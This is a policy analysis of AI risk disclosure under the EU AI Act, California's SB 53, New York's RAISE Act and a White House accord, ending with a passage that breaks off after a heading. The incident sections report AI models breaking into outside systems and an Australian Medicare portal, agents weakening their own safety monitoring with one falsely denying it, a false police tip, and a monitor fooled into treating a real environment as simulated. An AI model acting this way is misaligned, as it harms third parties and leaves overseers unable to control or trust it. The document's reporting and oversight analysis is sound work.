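- "Probability 1–5% a year, damage €1–10 billion" implies an expected loss of between €10 million and €500 million a year.
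- "Probability: unlikely, impact: high" does not imply any particular loss.

Even the first estimate is very broad, but a critic could dispute it, and the AI Office could compare it with another company's. Anthropic's "very low" would probably be acceptable under the Code for now. But companies must use "state-of-the-art" methods of estimating risk, so if a few developers started giving well-supported numbers, the AI Office could argue that labels no longer met the standard.

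Companies must also include a safety margin for errors in their tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If past tests have underestimated models by 10 percentage points, and better tools might add another 15 after release, the company should treat a model that scores 25% as dangerous. The Code requires only an "appropriate" margin and gives no figure, so a company could choose a margin of 2 points and call it appropriate. The lack of a figure is understandable, given Anthropic's trouble with its own numerical margin.

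Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed. They can't depend on the company financially, and they must have enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most tests. If a company searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator, it can go ahead without independent testing but must allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception is reasonable while there are few good evaluators, but it weakens the check when the AI Office most needs it, because the newest dangers will have the fewest experts.

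The Code does not set a maximum acceptable risk. It only requires companies to explain their decision about whether to release a model. If two companies each estimated a 1% chance of a disaster, one could release its model and the other could withhold it, and both could be following the Code.

### What the public gets to read

Most of this information goes only to the AI Office, which must keep it confidential under Article 78 of the Act. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A Model Report summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. System cards already do this, so a company could probably use one as its summary.

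There are good reasons not to publish a Model Report in full. It can reveal how a company trains its models and what it plans to do next. Publishing these details could let competitors copy them and speed up the development of dangerous models. Test samples might contain instructions for making a weapon, and a list of a safeguard's weaknesses would help attackers.

Confidentiality may also make companies more honest. A safety team with a worrying private estimate may be more willing to share it with a regulator than with investors and journalists. This argument is strongest for near misses, which companies could otherwise keep to themselves. The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But shareholders who sue in an American court can still seek the company's own copy of a report, even if the AI Office keeps its copy confidential.

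The main argument against keeping reports confidential is that only the AI Office can then catch errors in them, and it may have too few staff to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups later wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

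Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the regulator. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, then complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). However, an article linked from Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the blog post came first, but the public cannot see the notification or its date.

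The reasons for secrecy justify withholding parts of these documents, but not hiding that the documents exist. The AI Office could publish the date on which it received each Model Report, whether the company gave its risk estimates as numbers, and which outside evaluators took part. Publishing these facts would not help a competitor or a terrorist, but it would show which companies were late or vague and give them a reason to improve.

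The Code provides one outside check that doesn't depend on the AI Office. After releasing a model, a company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But the company writes the criteria for choosing evaluators, and it doesn't have to offer this access for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one.

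Employees are another check, because they can compare a confidential report with what they saw at work. In August 2026, the European Commission opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on others' models, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission also has a panel of 60 independent experts to advise on enforcement.

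### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For Anthropic, 3% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53.

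The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports more than thirty recipients and notes that companies can also be fined for half-truths in their answers. If the AI Office uses this power, misleading a European regulator could cost companies as much as misleading American investors.

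In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission then concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Uuk reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

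These questions suggest that the reporting system is working poorly, since a full incident report should already describe the victims, the causes and the company's response. Either the companies left out some of this information, or they did not think the Act required them to report everything the Commission wanted to know.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, so it had not yet fined either company over the incidents.

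Four months is a short time for a complex investigation, but some campaigners wanted faster action. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which signed a letter urging the EU to use its powers early, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Fines also carry political risk. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies.

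Lawmakers have delayed other parts of the Act through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were postponed to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From December 2, 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. While the package was still under negotiation, Lawfare noted that the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

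A legal exemption could limit those powers more than the Omnibus did. The Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Commission can punish the companies. But Article 55 of the Act requires companies to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The Commission could argue that a company that let a model escape during testing had assessed those risks badly.

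The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy, since a model that breaks into a hospital's network does the same damage whether or not it is on the market. But the exemption is part of the law, while the Code's commitment to manage risks throughout a model's life is voluntary. The Commission's guidelines cannot settle the matter, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

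## What California, New York and Washington require

Congress has not passed a counterpart to the EU AI Act, so the binding American rules on disclosing catastrophic risk come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement with six companies.

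### What SB 53 makes companies do

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. All of them must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. Stricter duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security and outside evaluation. The law doesn't say how strict the framework must be on any of them. But under the text that AGORA reproduces, the state can fine a company that fails to comply with its own framework, so promises that used to be voluntary are now enforceable.

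California's power to enforce a company's promises may depend on which document contains them. OpenAI's promise to keep risk "acceptable" is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but its promise to halt development at the "Critical" level is in its *Preparedness Framework*. If only the first document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, California can enforce the vague promise but not the concrete one.

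A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could weaken a rule, release a model a week later and explain the change two weeks after that, although a court might hold it to the old version in the meantime.

A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. The report must summarise the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A delay like xAI's in publishing its Grok 4 model card would now probably break the law. However, the law sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries.

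California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This goes further than the EU's Code of Practice does for models that a company uses but does not sell. If Anthropic used an unreleased model to build its successor, the state should learn about the risk within months. The public would not, because lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to the legislature's analysis.

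If a company redacts a document that SB 53 requires, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. This rule may not apply to risk reports, which SB 53 doesn't require. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic blacked out even the title of an appendix, which is hard to reconcile with the rule.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

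A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. If a foreign government stole the weights of Anthropic's best model, the law would not require a report unless the theft led to death, injury or a catastrophe. The EU's Code gives companies five days to report the same theft. According to the California Assembly's analysis, lawmakers deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

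SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A company can't punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

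California's AI whistleblower protection doesn't cover interviews with journalists, and lawmakers dropped contractors from it. Leaving out contractors is a significant gap because a contractor who tests a model may know more about its dangers than most employees do. California's general whistleblower law still applies to employees whose jobs the AI protection doesn't cover.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $120 million a day in the first nine months of 2026. If a new model brought in a tenth of that, delaying its release by one day to finish the transparency report would cost $12 million, twelve times the maximum fine for releasing it without one. Bad publicity may deter a company more than the fine does.

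### Which statements could be illegal

SB 53 bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Unlike securities law, the ban does not require a connection to buying or selling shares, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview.

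The ban exempts a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions have to hold. An executive who sincerely believes that a safeguard works, but has never asked to see the test results, may be acting in good faith without being reasonable. Four invented examples show how the rule might work:

- "Our safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with biological weapons." If the company's own tests show 90%, this is false, and anyone who had seen the tests could hardly claim good faith.
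- "We ran every test that our framework requires." If a team skipped one, this is false too, but an executive whose staff had assured her that the tests were complete might have a defence.
- "The risk from our newest model is very low." If the company's safety team privately put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% a year, this is probably misleading, though the company could argue about what "very low" means.
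- "Advanced AI could pose existential risks." It is hard to think of any fact that would make this illegal.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is a harder case because Anthropic disclosed only in the confidential version that progress might already have more than doubled in speed. A critic could call the public version misleading for leaving out that doubt. Anthropic could reply that it gave its honest best estimate and let METR read the confidential version. That defence would probably be sufficient, but it would be weaker for a company that had shown its doubts to nobody.

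One objection in the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The law limits this problem by requiring a framework and transparency reports, so a large developer cannot stay completely silent. The good-faith exception, which lawmakers added later, also helps. Without it, a company that honestly reported a 99% success rate could have broken the law if a better test later showed 90%.

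Eight months after SB 53 took effect, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic still gave his estimate of the extinction risk, but that was a personal opinion about AI in general. A company's lawyers may be much more cautious about an official estimate for its own model, even though a sincere and well-supported estimate should not violate the ban.

### A complaint and a subpoena

In September 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 when it released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on "loss of control", and that the group said it had not done so.

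The Midas Project had grounds for its complaint because OpenAI's commitment was specific. The complaint is unusually easy to investigate, since outsiders can look for the documents. The Attorney General would have to prove only that OpenAI had broken its own rule, not that Astra was dangerous. OpenAI might still argue that its system card contained the assessments in another form, or that the commitment was not part of its framework under SB 53.

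California Attorney General Rob Bonta has gone further in another case, serving a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29 as part of a formal investigation that includes the Hugging Face break-in (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena demands evidence and does not establish that OpenAI broke any law. SB 53 may be of little use to him here, since it did not cover the break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake.

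OpenAI seems to agree that the law is too weak. It had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The public will get no official figures until after January 1, 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start producing yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. The summaries will be anonymous and combine all the companies' reports. There are so few large developers that even a short description could reveal which company was involved, so the office may have to leave out most of what readers would want to know. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

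### New York's faster deadline

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, copies much of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk and its ban on misleading statements. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from it in several ways:

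| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after confirming it or having good reason to believe it happened |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | every three months, or another schedule the office accepts |
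| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly official report | from January 2027 | from January 2028 |

The gap between New York's and California's deadlines can be wider than it looks. If a company found strong signs of an incident on the first of the month and confirmed it three weeks later, New York's deadline would fall on the fourth. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it, which would give it until early the next month.

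But a faster deadline only helps if the company has to report the incident. New York uses the same list of incidents as California, so a company might not have to report a theft under either law if no one had been hurt yet.

New York also requires large developers to file a statement identifying their main owners and contact persons, renew it every two years and pay a share of the new office's costs. These payments give the office funding that doesn't depend on yearly budget negotiations. The ownership list may show who profits from a model, but not what the model can do. Companies must also describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, whereas California requires them only to describe how they "approach" it. The words "in detail" could help New York reject a framework that is mostly boilerplate.

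### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page document:

- controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from breaking into systems
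- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that they agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by December 31. They also committed to have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

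Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord creates no legal duties, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The four layers also don't include publishing the auditor's findings. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive a damning report in June and share it only with its board.

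The order of the dates is also odd, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that auditors would normally check them against. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Until those exist, a company with low standards might pass its audit more easily than one with high standards.

Still, the Accord could indirectly gain some legal force. SB 53 bans false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which would include falsely announcing that an auditor had approved its controls. The law also requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, and an auditor's review could become one of those practices.

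### What an auditor could check

An auditor with full access could turn several of the vague statements in companies' disclosures into facts, but not all of them.

| Claim | What an auditor could do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share" of its code | calculate the percentage from the company's records |
| OpenAI's monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes | stage concerning activity and time the alerts |
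| Anthropic found no dangerous, consistent goals in Claude Opus 4.6 | read the test records and look for bad results that the company left out |
| The catastrophic risk is "very low" | check the reasoning and evidence, but not the probability itself |

Sampling makes this kind of work manageable. Suppose a company says its staff review every safety alert within a day, but 5% of the reviews are late. An auditor who checks 100 random alerts has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of finding at least one late review. This takes perhaps a week, and the auditor doesn't need a theory of how an AI catastrophe might happen.

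An auditor could still check whether the company's own experts believe the last claim in the table. If five safety researchers had privately given estimates between 1% and 10%, the auditor could report that range without revealing who gave which estimate. An auditor whom the company pays and can replace may be reluctant to do so. The Accord calls for independence, but Mascellino mentions no rule about who chooses or pays the auditor.

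### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would replace some of this trust with legal powers. None had become law by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

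Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so companies might have to disclose a danger without having to reduce it to any particular level. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would reverse the usual incentive to report vaguely, because a company that gave the regulator a vague report could lose weeks of sales while it answered questions.

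The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would probably change disclosure the most. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see results directly and depend less on the company's summary. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. However, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and Anthropic replaced its best model several times in less time than that.

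### What Anthropic asked lawmakers to require

In June 2026, the month it sent the SEC its draft prospectus, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals mainly for the US federal government. The proposals would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would include a rich company that builds dangerous models before it sells anything. SB 53's heavier duties might not apply to such a company.

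Developers would have to publish a safety framework, system cards and, at least every six months, a risk report. They would also have to name the executive responsible for the framework and certify every year that they had followed it. An independent evaluator would get the unredacted risk report and access to the most capable models. In a published review, the evaluator would state whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims and whether the redactions were appropriate.

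The most demanding proposal is that someone who reads the public version of a risk report should be able to reach "a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with access to everything the company knows. This is a better standard than a list of required topics, because an evaluator can test it by comparing the two readers' conclusions.

Anthropic's August report would probably pass that test on the overall level of catastrophic risk, since METR read the confidential version and agreed with the report's assessment. It would probably fail on how close the company was to its threshold for automated research.

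The proposals would fix some of the weaknesses in SB 53. Penalties would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, and companies would have to report the theft of a model even if the theft hurt nobody. To stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic also offers lawmakers several ways to let an agency block a model, for example after an independent evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe. It suggests a court might have to approve such orders.

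However, Anthropic does not ask for numerical probabilities, so a company could write "very low" in every risk report. Its definition of an incident also leaves out most cases in which a model escapes control without injuring anyone. It proposes giving companies 15 days to report incidents, five times as long as New York will allow.

Anthropic already publishes risk reports and works with outside evaluators, so these rules would cost it less than rivals that do neither. Companies that have already spent money on a precaution are often the first to want their competitors to do the same. This is a reason to check whether the details favour Anthropic, but not a good reason to reject the rules.

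### Too many rules or too few

Critics in industry and government mostly object to having different rules in every state. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the RAISE Act as another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's preference for a single federal law. So far this is a minor problem, since a company could use nearly the same framework and transparency reports in California and New York, but it would be serious if all fifty states demanded different reports. Both states can also accept incident reporting under a federal rule that is at least as strict as their own, if one is adopted.

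Others prefer to let the industry regulate itself. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Self-regulation can adapt faster than a statute, which is valuable when a test can become useless within months, but a company can abandon a voluntary standard just when following it becomes expensive.

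Safety advocates worry that the laws are too weak. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech companies weakened SB 53 by lobbying against stronger provisions. Shortly before the Accord, the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warned that relying indefinitely on voluntary commitments could lead to a decade of promises with "no enforceable accountability".

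A more basic objection is that disclosure does not make a model safe. Under SB 53, a company could truthfully publish that its new model had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and release it the same day, as long as its framework allowed this, and California would have no power under the law to stop the release. The Attorney General could fine a rival up to $1 million for publishing its report a day late, even if the rival's model was harmless. Anthropic concedes in its proposals that transparency alone is "not sufficient".

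## Who was told about the AI incidents of 2026, and when

Reporting deadlines usually run from the moment a company learns of an incident. In three well-documented cases from 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took weeks or months to discover what their models had done. Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website, and Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

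| | First three Claude break-ins | Fourth Claude break-in | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | False police tip (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | April or later | January | June 19 | July 18 |
| Company found it | July 24 | August | by August 12 | after mid-September |
| Company told the victim | July 27 (two of three) | by September 9 | September 10 | October 7 |
| Public learned of it | July 30 | by September 9 | September 24 | October 9 |
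| Prospectus | October 26 | October 26 | none published | no mention reported |

### How Anthropic found the break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 23, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had identified three break-ins by July 24 and contacted the victims on July 27. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on July 30 and did not name any government agency among those it had told.

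The response was quick, but the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for at least 85 days. The company said that neither it nor Irregular, which had built the tests, knew that the test machines were connected to the internet. It conceded that real-time monitoring or a more thorough review of its records would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The July search also missed a case. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The company found this in August, at least six months later, while collecting records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the four incidents it already knew about and nothing else as serious. If that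 search caught each incident only half the time, it would have had a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four again. The search is therefore probably good at finding incidents like these four, but it might still miss ones that look different.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In July, it had also taken some comfort that its newest model stopped once it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic re-ran that model from points within the incident, the model usually continued the attack.

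Anthropic said its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It could have avoided this by publishing only who had been affected and when in July, and explaining the causes after it had done the experiments. METR is now investigating all four incidents under an agreement that lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it, so someone outside the company will check the new explanation.

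### What investors read about the same break-ins

When Anthropic sent the SEC its confidential draft prospectus on June 1, at least two of the break-ins had already happened, but the company did not know about either. If it had gone public that month, a warning that its models "could" break into real systems would have described a past event as a possibility. Section 11 does not excuse a company for an honest mistake of this kind.

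By October, Anthropic knew about all four break-ins and disclosed them to investors. The prospectus and the company's own reports emphasise different things, judging by the passages reporters have quoted or described.

| | Anthropic's own reports | Prospectus, according to reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | access to several hundred rows of one company's data; deleted records; 15 outside systems affected in another incident | changed settings; access to one person's personal information |
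| Dates | January, and April or later | none quoted |
| Models' behaviour | biased reasoning and recklessness | no goals beyond their tasks, no attempt to evade oversight |
| Chance of a repeat | in a simulation, about 80% for Claude Mythos 5 and 30% for two newer models | none quoted |

Mills reports that, according to the prospectus, a model changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic did not mention this person in its July post or in the summary of its September report. The July post also left out the deleted records, which appear in the September report.

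The statement that the models did not try to evade oversight matches the September report, but investors needed more of that report to interpret it, because a model can get past oversight without trying to. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic also reported that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Neither finding is in the passages that reporters quoted, although the prospectus does warn that safety tests in general may be getting less reliable.

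Some of the warnings in the prospectus sound more hypothetical than they should. Nolan quotes a warning that misaligned behaviour in internal use "could" result in "models operating outside of our intended controls". Seventeen days earlier, Anthropic had reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction. Ortutay quotes another passage that begins "Even if our own models do not cause such harm". Anthropic could defend that wording because the passage refers to harmful action "at scale", which four break-ins arguably are not. It also disclosed the break-ins in the same document, which should help it if an investor sued over the word "could".

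### An email to a public inbox

On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance, runs this portal. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but the AI Incident Database lists no known access to personal Medicare information.

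Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces how the breach was disclosed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after reviewing "billions" of agent runs. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia at an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed on September 15 that the portal had a vulnerability. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

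The government was therefore responsible for part of the delay, but OpenAI had made its message easy to underestimate. It described the incident as a "security vulnerability", as an outside researcher might when reporting a flaw, although it did say that one of its models had read internal files. OpenAI offered a briefing, but officials did not hold one until September 22, and only then were they confident that they knew what the agent had done. A phone call to the agency's head of security would probably have shortened the delay by more than a week.

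Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24, after speaking to Sam Altman. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and that the way it had done so was also unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, described the data as "not particularly sensitive" but was concerned that the agent had broken in without being asked. The government opened an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

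OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". It took up to 54 days to find the breach, which the size of its review helps to explain. The size of the review doesn't explain why OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to send an email. It may have wanted to be sure of the facts first, but a short warning in August would have let Services Australia close the portal a month earlier.

OpenAI's unpublished draft prospectus of June could not mention the breach, because the company had submitted it eleven days earlier.

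### OpenAI's series of incident reports

In mid-September, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. By October 16, it had made 19 cases public, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

Four days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI handled uncertainty better than Anthropic had in July, because it told the public what had happened without claiming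 to know why.

The series is concrete, but readers would need to know how many runs OpenAI had searched, and how thoroughly, to interpret the count of 19. A company that searched more thoroughly would find more incidents and look worse.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," although it had none, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip ended up in spam and does not seem to have diverted police resources.

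Anthropic took more than two months to discover that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company notified the police on October 7, which was 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic judged the impact of this and similar incidents to be minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

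Investors would hardly consider a false tip material when nobody acted on it. The two-month gap in monitoring is more serious, because a model could have done something much worse on a real website during that time. If Anthropic published how long it took to notice each small incident, outsiders could see whether its monitoring was improving.

### Whether earlier reports had warned of this

Anthropic had described milder versions of the behaviour in earlier system cards, which it says covered both biased reasoning and recklessness. For example, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical in a business simulation, then found reasons to do it. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' login credentials.

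Some of these warnings included numbers. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic found through monitoring that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. A model that gives ten million responses a day could do this almost 1,000 times a day and still be below that rate. Readers also can't tell from the percentage whether the typical case is a harmless shortcut or a break-in.

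The risk reports gave less warning. Anthropic (2025) had argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. The break-ins do not refute this, since they involved later models and nothing catastrophic followed. They are a bigger problem for the February 2026 report, which relied partly on the clean record of earlier Claude models. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the report's main subject, had broken into real systems, and no one noticed for six months. Anthropic may still have been right that the model had no dangerous goals, because the break-in gave no sign of them. But a lack of reported problems is weaker evidence when a company can miss a break-in for that long.

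In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a news report on Webull. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

### Which rules required a report

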